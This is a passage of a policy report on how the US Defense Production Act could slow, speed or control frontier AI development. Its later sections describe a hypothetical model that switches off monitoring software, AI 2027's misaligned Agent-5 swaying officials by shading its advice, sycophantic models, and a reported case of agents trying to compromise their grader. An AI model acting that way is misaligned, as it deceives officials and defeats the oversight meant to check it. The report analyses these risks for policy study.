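- The defense covers only federal and state antitrust law. A developer that sells in Europe could still face the European Commission, which fined carmakers about a billion dollars after their joint work on cleaner engines turned into a deal not to exceed the legal minimum.
- Section 708 protects only agreements that the president initiates. If developers had settled on a slower pace in their own talks this autumn, a later agreement wouldn't cover what they had already done.

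The biggest obstacle for now is probably that a section 708 agreement can't start until the president or his delegate wants it to. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. The Attorney General has to consult the FTC about an agreement, but the FTC can't veto it.

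A president could use the same procedure to speed up AI development. Developers could pool their chips for one very large training run, share their best methods or divide up research to avoid duplicating work. This would resemble the administration's agreements on nuclear fuel and munitions more closely than a pause would, because both aim to increase supply. The Attorney General would have to explain why rivals couldn't achieve the same thing separately, which might be hard while each is already raising enormous sums to build data centers.

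### Could the government use force instead?

Companies that won't slow down voluntarily might still have to obey an order. Bullock and colleagues examined whether existing laws would let the government track and license advanced chips and the training and release of frontier models. They concluded that the full system would need new legislation, and that a president generally shouldn't create something so significant without Congress. But they thought the Act could provide parts of the system.

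The government could again use section 705, which covers information, to require regular reports from developers. Reports wouldn't slow development by themselves, but they could make a voluntary pause easier to trust, because officials would know if a developer had secretly started a large training run. Officials would have to keep most of the details from the other developers, which could help stop a safety agreement from turning into a cartel.

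The government could also attach security conditions to its funding and orders. Title III awards already come with considerable oversight. For example, a chip company that took an award might have to report who bought its largest shipments, or a developer might have to meet a standard for protecting its model weights. But the leading developers don't need Title III money, so conditions would work better on their suppliers.

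A military contract could likewise require strong protection for the weights of any model the Pentagon buys. If the public version used the same weights, that protection would cover it too. But a developer could reject a rated order whose terms it doesn't normally accept, unless Commerce overrode that right. And a contract condition can't govern models the government isn't buying.

The power to allocate computing is the Act's strongest potential tool for slowing AI development. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to turn it into a partial licensing system. The government could direct scarce chips only to developers that met the Commerce Department's safety requirements, or it could order the remaining developers to put other work ahead of dangerous frontier models. They call this "an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I" and think it is unlikely. The government has since revived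 allocation with its scrap-metal order of August 2026, but that order doesn't restrict what anyone may make from the scrap.

The government would need to move many of a developer's chips to slow it much. In the earlier example, a training run on 100,000 chips took 29 days. To stretch it to six months, the government would have to take away about 84% of the chips for the whole run. It would also need to monitor how those chips were used, because the order might not slow progress much if the developer could use them to run existing models that help design the next one.

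### A law written to increase production

The main objection to all of these ways of slowing AI development is that Congress wrote the Act to get things made. It does not empower the government to license or ban a model. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that even during the pandemic, the government used priority orders to stimulate production rather than to prevent or regulate it.

One defense of the reporting requirement is that safety testing is part of production. This argument works for a questionnaire about tests, but it is much less convincing for an order to stop training, because a manufacturer that tests a product still intends to sell it.

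Allocation has always restricted some production, as it did with metals in the Korean War, but those restrictions freed up material for something the military needed. An order moving chips from training to cyber defense would fit that pattern, at least if the defenders needed the chips. An order that left the chips idle would not fit it, so the government would have to argue that preventing a dangerous model promotes national defense by itself. The Act's wording may be broad enough for that, but a court could well ask for clearer authority from Congress before accepting what amounts to a licensing system.

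Baker's proposals would settle some of these questions in advance. He wants Congress to explain how far allocation goes, decide whether an order under the Act can override health and safety laws, and require more detailed reports on how the government uses the Act in emergencies. He also suggests that the executive branch get an opinion on allocation from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Otherwise, he expects the government to be in court when it needs to act quickly.

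However, he is mostly thinking about speed. He wants section 708 to help mobilize the industry during a foreign "breakout", in which a rival country gains a decisive advantage in AI. A clearer allocation power would help a president direct chips to a favored training run as well as away from a dangerous one.

Either use would require officials who understand how developers train models, and section 708 makes the antitrust defense depend on active government supervision. To help agencies find this expertise, section 703 lets them hire outside the normal civil service rules, and section 710 allows a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. Bullock and colleagues found no active reserve units in 2024 and blamed underfunding and mismanagement. Baker put the top salary under section 703 at about $207,000, when a new computer science PhD could earn up to $600,000 at a leading technology company.

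## What can courts and Congress do to limit the Act's use?

A company that receives an order under the Act can ask a court to block it, and Congress can rewrite the Act or let it expire. Courts are much more willing to decide what the Act allows than to question whether the country needs what the president ordered. Congress has more power over the Act, but so far it has mostly renewed it.

### The steel mills

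In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared that a steel shortage would endanger American troops. On 8 April he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

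Truman could have tried to use the Defense Production Act. Title II, which hadn't yet expired, let the government acquire real estate such as a steel mill, if necessary by starting condemnation proceedings in court. The government told the justices that this procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. It argued instead that the Constitution let the president act in an emergency. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the power to seize the mills.

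Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them. His categories apply to AI fairly easily:

| What Congress has done | The president's position | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | Strongest | A rated order for priority access to a model the developer already sells |
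| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain (Jackson's "zone of twilight") | An order, citing no statute, to keep serving federal agencies |
| Forbidden it, openly or by implication | Weakest | Seizing a developer's model weights, since Congress let the requisition power expire |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category, because Congress had set up other ways to deal with strikes and hadn't included seizure among them.

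An order that rests on the Act is therefore much easier to defend in court than Truman's was, but the president has to show that the Act covers it. If a court decided that allocation doesn't include rewriting a developer's contract terms, an order like the one Hegseth threatened would no longer fall in the first category. And if a president took control of the civilian market for chips without making the findings the Act requires, he would be defying a limit Congress had set.

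### What a court would question

Section 101 lets the president prioritize contracts when he "deems" it necessary or appropriate for national defense. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court considered similar wording in a law that let the CIA director dismiss employees. It held that courts couldn't review the director's judgment under the usual standards, though they could still hear constitutional claims. A developer's argument that the Pentagon didn't need its model would therefore probably fail.

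A challenger would have a better chance arguing about what the Act means. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading, so Commerce can't win simply by offering a plausible definition of "allocate" or "services". In the tariffs ruling of February 2026, the government lost over the meaning of the statute, not because the justices doubted there was an emergency.

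The Act also frees the government from much of the procedure that companies could normally challenge. Section 709 exempts actions under the Act from the main procedural sections of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and decisions, and substitutes a lighter requirement. An agency must publish a proposed regulation and allow at least 30 days for comment, but it can issue a temporary regulation first in "urgent and compelling circumstances", as Commerce did with its scrap-metal order. A rated order to a single company isn't a regulation, so the public gets no chance to comment on it.

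The exemption doesn't cover the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on judicial review, so a court can still strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary. But those sections don't apply to the president, so a developer would normally have to sue the official who carried out the order and challenge that official's reasons.

### How fast could a company get help?

A federal judge can issue a *temporary restraining order* within a day, sometimes before the government has replied. It usually lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once. After that, the company needs a *preliminary injunction*, which blocks the government's order until the case is over. For either, the company must persuade the judge that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that blocking the government's order is fair and in the public interest.

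It is uncertain whether a court will suspend a government action while it hears a challenge. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the companies immediately asked for a restraining order, which a judge refused on 9 April. Another judge granted an injunction on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended it the same day. Truman kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled, 55 days after the seizure. More recently, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend one of the designations against Anthropic and didn't rule on it until late September.

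Delays like these could decide the outcome for a developer. In the earlier example, the Pentagon took 60% of a cluster at the start of a 29-day training run. If a court returned the chips after 22 days, the run would finish about 13 days late. If the court took 55 days, as in the steel case, the run would finish 33 days late, a delay longer than the original run.

A judge might still refuse to block an order while the case is pending, because the harm to the developer would look like a matter of money and time. The government pays for what it orders, and section 707 protects the developer from liability to customers whose contracts it can't fulfill because it complied, even if the order is later found invalid. An order to hand over model weights or train a model without safeguards would be easier to block, because a court couldn't undo the disclosure or the training afterward.

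### More than 50 renewals

Unlike an ordinary law, most of the Act expires unless Congress votes to renew it. That should give Congress regular chances to impose limits, but it has renewed the Act at least 53 times, often with little debate.

The latest renewal was part of a stopgap funding bill, and few members would shut down the government over how the Act applies to AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) placed the renewal in a draft of the bill just after provisions on grain inspection, a Forest Service program and food aid. The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 in August, and the House passed it by 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

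The Congressional Research Service (2026) suggested in February that extending the Act for five or six years would save Congress effort later, while a short extension might give it more time to work on amendments. But the Act has had four expiry dates in little more than a year (30 September 2025, then 30 January, 30 September and 11 December 2026), and Congress has yet to pass the amendments.

In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the Act as a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that both parties use to subsidize favored industries. This helps explain why the sunset has restrained presidents so little, since members of Congress who dislike one president's use of the Act often expect to like the next one's.

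### When the Act lapsed

Congress has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. In 2025 it missed the 30 September deadline to renew it during a government shutdown. The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November also extended the Act to 30 January 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2025).

At their usual rate, agencies would have placed about 42,000 ratings in 43 days. They could arguably still place many of those under contracts they had rated before the lapse. A short lapse therefore has little effect on the Pentagon's routine purchases. It would matter much more to a president who wanted to use the Act on an industry that has no rated contracts yet.

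The earlier lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and spanned all the fighting in the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed an order that used older laws to keep giving military orders priority. One of them, the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces and take over a plant that refuses them. It refers to "articles or materials", so the government could more easily use it for chips than for access to an AI model.

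### What doesn't expire

Four sections of the Act have no expiry date:

- Section 104 says the Act can't be used for wage or price controls without Congress's approval, and limits its use to make companies help with chemical or biological weapons.
- Section 707 protects companies from liability for obeying orders.
- Section 708 provides the antitrust defense for voluntary agreements.
- Section 721 lets the government review foreign investments in American companies.

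Section 705, the power to demand information, isn't permanent. If Congress let the Act lapse, the government could lose its power to make developers report on their models, unless the disputed two-year extension in that section still applies. Developers could still use section 707 as a defense if someone sued them over an order they had obeyed before the lapse, and the president could still sponsor an agreement between them that gives them a defense against antitrust claims.

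The imbalance is limited because Section 707 applies only when there is an order to obey, and the government would have lost nearly all of its powers to issue one. But officials overseeing a voluntary agreement between developers would have to rely on information that the developers volunteered or that the agreement required.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The main attempt to revise the Act is H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on 25 February with two other Republicans and two Democrats. The House Financial Services Committee approved it on 15 April by 41 votes to 0. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

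| Subject | Now | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the civilian market for a material | Two presidential findings | The same findings, a declared emergency or disaster, and a limit of one year plus one extension of up to 180 days |
| Large section 303 projects | An act of Congress above $50 million, unless the president waives it | Written notice to Congress above $100 million, with no waiver |
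| Buying shares in companies | Not mentioned | Allowed if the government ends up with less than 15% |
| Maximum fine for disobeying an order or withholding information | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Demands for information | "Necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion | "Necessary" |
| Lawsuits against the government's actions | Various federal courts | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 | 30 September 2031 |

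The funding changes would stop a president from using an emergency to skip the required determinations, but would require only a notice to Congress for even the largest project. The twelve coal awards of June 2026 could probably have gone ahead under these rules.

The rules on buying shares would make it hard for the government to take a stake in a leading AI developer. The official in charge of the Act's fund would first have to report that the company couldn't raise more equity privately on reasonable terms. The government would also have to give Congress the investment documents within ten days and try to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible.

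The bill would make another reporting requirement like Biden's harder to defend. Commerce would have to argue that it needed a developer's test results, whereas today it can argue that asking for them is appropriate. The higher fine would hardly worry a large developer, and the bill does not change the possible prison term.

The bill would also set up a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the committee that coordinates the Act across the government. The subcommittee would define which technologies it covers, and would have to consider including AI, robotics and semiconductors. It would mainly study how the covered technologies affect national defense and how agencies and industry could use them. It would have no power to regulate AI models, but it might give the government a place to build the technical knowledge it would need in an AI emergency.

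### Fewer rules and a single court

Some of the bill's less prominent provisions would remove limits. Agencies could "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies under Title I. The bill takes its definition of critical technologies from the Act's rules on foreign investment, which rely heavily on export-control lists, so advanced AI chips would probably qualify. Whether AI models qualify could change as the government changes its export controls.

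The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill doesn't define "relevant". The word could cover Commerce's own rules on priorities and allocation, including the "item not supplied" ground that Anthropic might have used against Hegseth. Commerce can already override that ground, but the bill would give officials a clearer basis for doing so.

When using Title III, the president could also waive permitting rules for the infrastructure needed to produce critical technologies. That plainly includes a chip factory, and a president might argue that it includes a data center if the model trained there counted as a critical technology. But the bill refers to regulations, so it wouldn't let him waive a requirement that Congress had set by statute.

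The bill would also let companies and officials draft voluntary agreements less publicly, by deleting the paragraphs of section 708 that require advance public notice, open meetings and a full transcript. Developers could then negotiate a joint pause, or a joint effort to go faster, with far fewer outsiders watching.

The bill's court provision might matter most to a developer that wanted to fight an order. It would require any challenge to an order under the Act to start in the D.C. Circuit. This would prevent conflicting rulings like the two on Anthropic, and might produce a final ruling sooner. But an appeals court isn't set up to hear witnesses, and the developer would lose the chance to ask a local trial judge for a restraining order.

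The bill would strengthen public participation in one respect. The Act's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would no longer cover the section on rulemaking, so Commerce would normally have to follow the notice-and-comment process. But officials could still act quickly in many cases, because that process has exceptions for military functions and for good cause.

### How much would an emergency requirement restrain a president?

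The Congressional Research Service interprets the bill as allowing the president to use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. But the text adds that condition only to the subsection on controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", not to the rest of section 101. The Pentagon could therefore keep placing routine rated orders in peacetime, and it could send one to an AI developer without any declared emergency. Because the subsection mentions only materials, the government might also argue that the condition doesn't apply to cloud computing.

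The narrower reading is also more practical, since the Pentagon could hardly depend on emergencies for its ordinary purchasing. If Congress wants to limit all of Title I to emergencies, it will have to say so more clearly and exempt routine military orders.

Even where the condition applies, a president could meet it by declaring an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets him do this without Congress and renew the emergency every year. Congress can pass a resolution to end it, but he can veto the resolution. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress did not override either veto.

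A president might not need a new declaration, because the bill doesn't require the emergency to be recent. Biden's order used the 2015 cyberattack emergency for its rules on foreign cloud customers, and for the coal program, Trump cited an energy emergency he had declared fifteen months earlier.

The condition would still help, because the president would have to use the power "to address" the emergency he named, and so would have to explain the connection in public. An order moving chips to companies that defend hospitals from foreign hackers would fit the 2015 emergency well, but one moving them to a single developer's next training run would fit it badly, and a rival could point that out in court. The one-year limit is probably a firmer restraint, because a court can check a date far more easily than judge an emergency, though it wouldn't have stopped the scrap-metal order, which lasts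 exactly a year.

### The deadline and the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026 and take control on 3 January. By 12 November they had at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, 55 Senate seats, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Republican majority can still pass laws until 3 January, but most bills need 60 Senate votes, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

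CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap funding bill looked inevitable when members returned on 30 November. The White House had suggested funding the government through 31 March, while Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, preferred February. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step on 3 December toward combining a stopgap with the annual defense bill. He hadn't released the text, so it wasn't yet clear whether the package would extend the Act, or for how long.

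A package like that could also include parts of H.R. 7688. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would add the same one-year limit on controlling civilian markets to the defense bill. If Congress doesn't pass the reforms before its term ends on 3 January, H.R. 7688 will expire and its supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

The new majority could investigate the Act's use immediately. Democrats have promised "intense oversight" of the Pentagon's contracts and investments since 2025, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). They could, for example, demand the documents behind Hegseth's threat to Anthropic or ask what legal advice he received.

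Passing new limits would be harder, because Democrats would need roughly 35 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans to override a veto. But the sunset gives them an advantage they wouldn't have with a permanent law. If Trump vetoed an extension with limits attached, the powers would expire. A House majority could also block an extension by itself.

Using that advantage would put the Pentagon's everyday priority system at risk, and could lead to a government shutdown if the extension was part of a spending bill. Democrats also might not want to weaken the Act much. Many of them supported Biden's use of it, and a later Democratic president might want to use section 705 to make AI developers report again.

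## How could a crisis turn the Act towards faster and less supervised AI development?

The limits on the Act are weakest in an emergency. Courts rarely second-guess a president about national defense, he can waive most of the Act's conditions on spending, and Congress seldom changes the law within weeks. A president who wanted better AI quickly could use the Act to move chips to one developer, pay it and set its delivery date. The Act doesn't let him repeal safety laws or order a developer to skip its own tests, but developers do most of their testing voluntarily, so a tight deadline could lead them to cut much of it.

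Baker wants the government to prepare these powers for an AI emergency, but also warns that in a crisis the government is "more likely to overreach" and to neglect long-term consequences.

### Hypothetical: a cyberattack on the power grid

This example is hypothetical. In 2027, a hostile state uses AI agents to shut down parts of the American power grid, and several cities lose electricity for days. Developer A has a model that repairs software flaws faster than any human team and is about to start training a much better one. The president wants the new model defending the grid as soon as possible.

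Training the new model requires 5 × 10^26 operations. A has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second as in the earlier examples, so training would take about 145 days. A plans 84 days of safety testing after that, so it expects to deliver the model on day 229.

### The finding

The president starts by finding that frontier AI is essential to the national defense. He needs this finding for section 303 funding, unless he waives the requirement, but not for rated orders, because the Department of Energy or Homeland Security can approve a program to protect the grid without him. Every agency would also learn from the finding what he wants.

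Trump made a similar finding about petroleum on 22 October 2026. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act To Increase Petroleum Production* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also found that expanding production and refining was necessary to avert a shortfall that would "severely impair national defense capability". Yet the United States pumps more crude oil than any other country, and CBS News reports that it makes 9.5 million barrels of gasoline a day and uses 8.9 million. A president could therefore find a looming shortfall in AI too, despite America's lead in the field.

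A legal challenge to the finding would probably fail, because defending the power grid from a foreign attack falls within even a narrow definition of national defense. Baker does expect companies to argue that the government is using the Act for AI beyond the "traditional" needs of national defense, and Grabow complains about the "ever-expanding definition" of national defense.

### Chips and electricity

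The Pentagon, which also wants the model for its own networks, gives A a contract with the highest priority rating, DX. Baker notes that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve a DX rating, which wouldn't take long in a crisis. A uses the rating to rent 150,000 more chips from cloud companies. Developer B, a rival, was about to train a model on some of those chips, but its unrated order now has to wait. If A can use all 250,000 chips efficiently, its training run takes 58 days instead of 145.

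According to Baker, the Biden administration used priority ratings on supply contracts during the pandemic so that Merck could help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. But Merck, unlike B, was a willing partner.

B has a better legal position if it owns its chips and has never rented them out. The government would then probably need an allocation order, and Commerce's rules require such orders to spread the burden fairly. Even so, B might not win until A's training run was nearly over. The run takes 58 days, and in 1952 the steel companies waited 55 days for the Supreme Court to return their mills.

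A also wants electricity for a new data center. Baker points to a separate power in Title I for maximizing domestic energy supplies, which the government used to direct energy sales during California's energy crisis of 2000–2001. He can imagine a president using it to route electricity to data centers. Supplying a data center doesn't obviously maximize energy supplies, so the Department of Energy might have to use its general allocation power instead. The main obstacle would probably be that hospitals and water plants would need the same electricity.

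### Emergency money

The president can use an emergency to waive the conditions on section 303 funding. Trump did this in his October memorandum, citing an energy emergency he had declared 21 months earlier.

A waiver doesn't supply any money, though. At the two dollars per chip per hour assumed earlier, using 250,000 chips for 58 days would cost about $695 million, nearly all of the $750 million that the Act's fund may carry over from one year to the next. The Pentagon could pay from its ordinary budget, or Congress could provide more, as it did within weeks when the pandemic began. Congress could also make the money conditional on independent testing. This may be its best chance to influence the project, but members would have to ask for tests while their constituents had no electricity.

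### The deadline

The Pentagon's order requires delivery on day 90. Training takes 58 days, which leaves 32 for testing.

| | Training | Testing | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's original plan | 145 days | 84 days | Day 229 |
| Extra chips, full testing | 58 days | 84 days | Day 142 |
| Extra chips, government deadline | 58 days | 32 days | Day 90 |

With the extra chips, A could finish every test and still deliver to the government 87 days early. The deadline makes delivery another 52 days earlier, and A has to cut 52 days of testing to meet it.

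No official has told A to skip a test. A could say that it can't responsibly deliver before day 142. But Commerce's rules don't clearly let a supplier reject a delivery date for that reason, and few executives would want to argue about it during a blackout.

Even without a deadline, priority for government work can reduce testing. Testing a large model takes chips and skilled staff. If the contract doesn't mention safety tests, A may have to postpone them whenever rated work needs the same chips. The people checking A's public chatbot might also be moved to the grid project for months. The government could avoid much of this by listing the tests in the contract, which would give them the same priority as the rest of the order. A could then presumably use its rating to require outside evaluators to do its work before their other clients'.

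During the COVID-19 pandemic, priority ratings sped up vaccine production, but manufacturers still needed the Food and Drug Administration's permission before they could supply the public. Congress hasn't given any agency the power to approve AI models before release, so a president could deploy a barely tested model without waiving any federal testing law. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write the rules for military AI instead of leaving them to the Pentagon or the developers.

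State laws on frontier models, which mostly require developers to publish or report information, would still apply. The administration could argue that a federal order overrides them, as it did for the Sable oil pipeline. Baker notes that Congress usually says so expressly when it wants a law to apply "notwithstanding any other law", but he can imagine the government claiming that an emergency statute overrides other laws anyway.

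### Liability and secrecy

Before delivery, A's lawyers ask who will pay if the model cuts off a hospital by mistake. The administration states in the order that section 707 protects A, much as Trump did for glyphosate makers. Baker thinks the section doesn't cover injury claims, but the judge in the Sable case thought its text could cover them.

Developers might not accept such an uncertain promise. Baker recalls that a separate law already protected companies making medical supplies for a pandemic. Even so, some companies appear to have held back in 2020 until Congress confirmed that the law covered respirators. A might similarly refuse to deliver until Congress passed a clear law, and the delay would give A more time for tests.

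If A's executives believe the promise, they have less reason to insist on the missing 52 days of testing. A court might later decide that section 707 doesn't cover the accident, and the victims might then get compensation, but A would already have deployed the model.

Suppose A's shortened tests show that the model sometimes turns off monitoring software that slows it down, and the government classifies the results. It would have a good reason to, because publishing the weaknesses of a system that guards the grid would help the attacker. But then independent researchers can't argue that the fault is serious, and B can't check whether its own models have it.

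The power to classify comes from outside the Act, and section 705's confidentiality rule covers only information the government collects under that section. Neither has to keep the results from Congress or from evaluators with security clearances. If Congress required the fuller emergency reports that Baker wants, it could ask for a list of the tests a developer hadn't finished before delivery.

### How the Act was used in the Iran war

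The war with Iran shows how the government has used the Act in a real crisis, though one mainly about fuel. The Trump administration relied heavily on funding, which took time. Trump signed his first energy determinations about seven weeks after the war began, and the first large awards came about seven weeks after that.

The Department of Energy moved much faster when it used an order, directing Sable to restart its pipeline about two weeks into the war, although that dispute began before the war. This case may be a better guide to how the Act might be used on AI than the threat against Anthropic, because an AI developer could, like Sable, welcome an order that helped it get past a regulator.

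In October, Vice President JD Vance announced that the administration would use the Act to expand a refinery in Tyler, Texas. According to Frudd, he said the refinery would make "commercial-grade and military-spec fuel", so the project would serve ordinary drivers as well as the military. Similarly, an AI developer could use a defense contract to build a model faster and then sell it to the public.

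Patrick De Haan of GasBuddy told CBS News that he didn't expect the refinery money to have "any impact", partly because world markets set the price of oil. A cloud company can reassign its chips much faster than a refinery can add capacity, so a rated order could affect AI development faster than the energy grants affected fuel.

The administration also used section 708 during the war to let weapons makers coordinate. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* found no reports of an Attorney General ever rejecting an agreement an agency proposed under the section, perhaps because officials fix problems beforehand. If a president asked developers to pool their chips in a war, the Attorney General's approval might be easier to get than the statute suggests.

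### Published scenarios

The best-known story about the Act and AI is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025). It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American developer, through a race with China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *AI 2027* is meant as a prediction, not a recommendation, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI to match humans at most tasks, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

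The government uses the Act, or plans to, at three points in *AI 2027*:

| Date in the story | What the government does | Would the Act allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Gives OpenBrain's Pentagon contract a DX rating | Yes |
| August 2027 | Makes a backup plan "to take trailing companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain" | Doubtful if the companies object, since the power to requisition property expired in 1953 |
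| November 2027, in one ending | Uses the Act to "effectively shut down" five rivals' most advanced projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain | Perhaps, mainly because the companies agree |

The transfer raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, the same 2.5-fold increase that A gets in the hypothetical. *AI 2027* concedes that if the rivals' chief executives resisted, the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". In the story they accept token payments instead of suing, and they and many of their staff join OpenBrain.

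This kind of consent could weaken the courts' role more than any clever reading of the statute. Judges can stop an unlawful order only if someone sues. The favored developer has no reason to sue, and rivals who have made a deal no longer have one. An ordinary citizen would struggle to show that a transfer of chips had caused them the personal harm needed to sue.

The two endings of *AI 2027* don't support a simple case against the Act. In the hopeful one, OpenBrain loses its lead over China by stopping to make its AI safe, then slowly regains it with the help of computing power transferred under the Act. In the other, the president never makes the transfer, but OpenBrain continues with a dangerous model and AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

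*Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, predicts a more gradual change. It expects "an evolving application of US government control over frontier AI labs", with officials adding controls as their security fears grow. It lists thirteen kinds of control, including deciding who gets computing power, restricting what researchers may publish and buying shares in developers. One of its scenarios begins in late 2029, when American spies learn of a Chinese breakthrough.

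The essay describes a full government takeover as unlikely. Some leading developers belong to companies that are worth more than a trillion dollars and have built their plans around AI. A reader replied that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. A co-author answered that the government can control how AI affects national security without owning the companies.

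The Act suits this gradual approach. A president could prioritize one contract in March, buy shares in June and allocate chips in September, and none of these decisions would look like a takeover on its own. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the United States is "already moving along the soft-nationalization path" and gives Biden's reporting requirement as an example. That example seems weak, because the requirement was only a questionnaire and Trump ended it after a year. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic would be a better example, although he didn't carry it out.

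### Misaligned AI and the advice it gives

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims its makers didn't intend. One worry is that, in a crisis, such a system could benefit from the measures a president would be most tempted to order. This is speculative, and there is no known case of an AI system trying to get officials to use the Act.

In the hypothetical, oversight is weaker because A has 52 fewer days to discover that its model has the wrong aims. A also has more chips to run copies of the model, while B has fewer to build a comparable model that might expose the problem. If the government classifies the test results, fewer outsiders can spot a warning sign.

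Officials in a crisis might well use AI to summarize intelligence, compare options and draft the president's findings. A misaligned system advising them could influence their decisions without saying anything false. It could do things an honest but hurried analyst might also do, such as putting the most alarming report at the top of a summary, or describing delivery on day 229 and day 90 without mentioning day 142.

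*AI 2027* imagines this in its darker ending, where a misaligned model called Agent-5 gains influence partly by "modulating its advice" to officials. It persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same case about America to Beijing. Both governments then create special economic zones for new factories, where "red tape is waived". The few people who suspect Agent-5 have only circumstantial evidence.

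Officials would find this kind of influence hard to detect because many sincere people would give the same advice. Speed is often the right choice in a war, so officials could infer little about an AI system's aims from its recommendation to hurry. They could ask models from several developers, or people who hadn't used AI to form their views. But if one developer had most of the chips, officials would have fewer good models to ask.

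A model could also give bad advice without any hidden plan. An earlier model in *AI 2027* gives users the answers they want, so it would encourage a president who already wanted to race. In the hypothetical, officials might even ask A's model whether A should get more chips, and they could miss a conflict of interest that would be obvious if the advice came from A's sales director.

The full argument holds only if the system keeps the same aims over weeks or months and understands which policies would help it, and if officials rely on it heavily. In their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to compromise the system grading them. This is some evidence that AI systems can work together against a check on them, but interfering with a test is very different from manipulating a government.

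It isn't clear that a misaligned system would benefit from a crisis either, since people might check it less in a quiet year. A war could bring intelligence officers and security inspectors into its developer's offices, and they might notice something the company's own staff had missed. Agent-5 puts reliability ahead of speed and mostly follows the rules, because a drastic move might prompt people to shut it down.

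### Could more government control make AI safer?

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation into what a national AI project would require, found "severe vulnerabilities" in the security of frontier AI. One is that American data centers depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components. If a foreign state stole A's model weights, it could run the model without A's safeguards, however carefully A had tested them. A government order that came with guards and security inspections might therefore prevent more harm than the lost testing would cause. However, the investigation also acknowledges that people might not be able to control a superintelligence at all, in which case guarding the weights wouldn't be enough.

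Government officials could also provide a check on the developer. In *AI 2027*, they join company executives on a committee that decides whether OpenBrain should stop using a suspicious model. Without the committee, the executives would have made the decision alone. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

Another reply is that developers already race without any orders. If B were a month from releasing a similar model, A might cut its testing to 32 days on its own. A government contract could even reduce the pressure on A, because it would have a guaranteed customer whatever B did.

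The danger from an adversary could also outweigh the danger from a poorly tested model. If all else is equal, deploying early is better when the harm the new model would prevent during the extra days of testing is greater than the loss from a disaster multiplied by the chance that those tests would prevent it.

If the attacks cost $100 million a day and the model would stop them, a 52-day delay costs $5.2 billion. If a serious fault in the model would cause $100 billion of damage, the extra testing is worth the delay only if it has more than a 5.2% chance of preventing that damage. If the loss could be $10 trillion, a chance of about one in 2,000 is enough. Officials would see the daily harm from the attacks in the news, but they would have to guess how large the loss from a faulty model could be and how likely testing would be to prevent it. The deadline would cut the tests that could improve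 those guesses.

Finally, the Act may not speed up AI very much. Rozenshtein thinks powers that Congress designed for steel mills and tank factories map "awkwardly" onto AI. The government can use the Act to move chips, but not to produce research ideas or force researchers to stay in their jobs. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, stresses *tacit knowledge*, the know-how gained from experience that is hard to write down. If the government took B's chips and its best researchers quit, the country could lose expertise that A couldn't replace.

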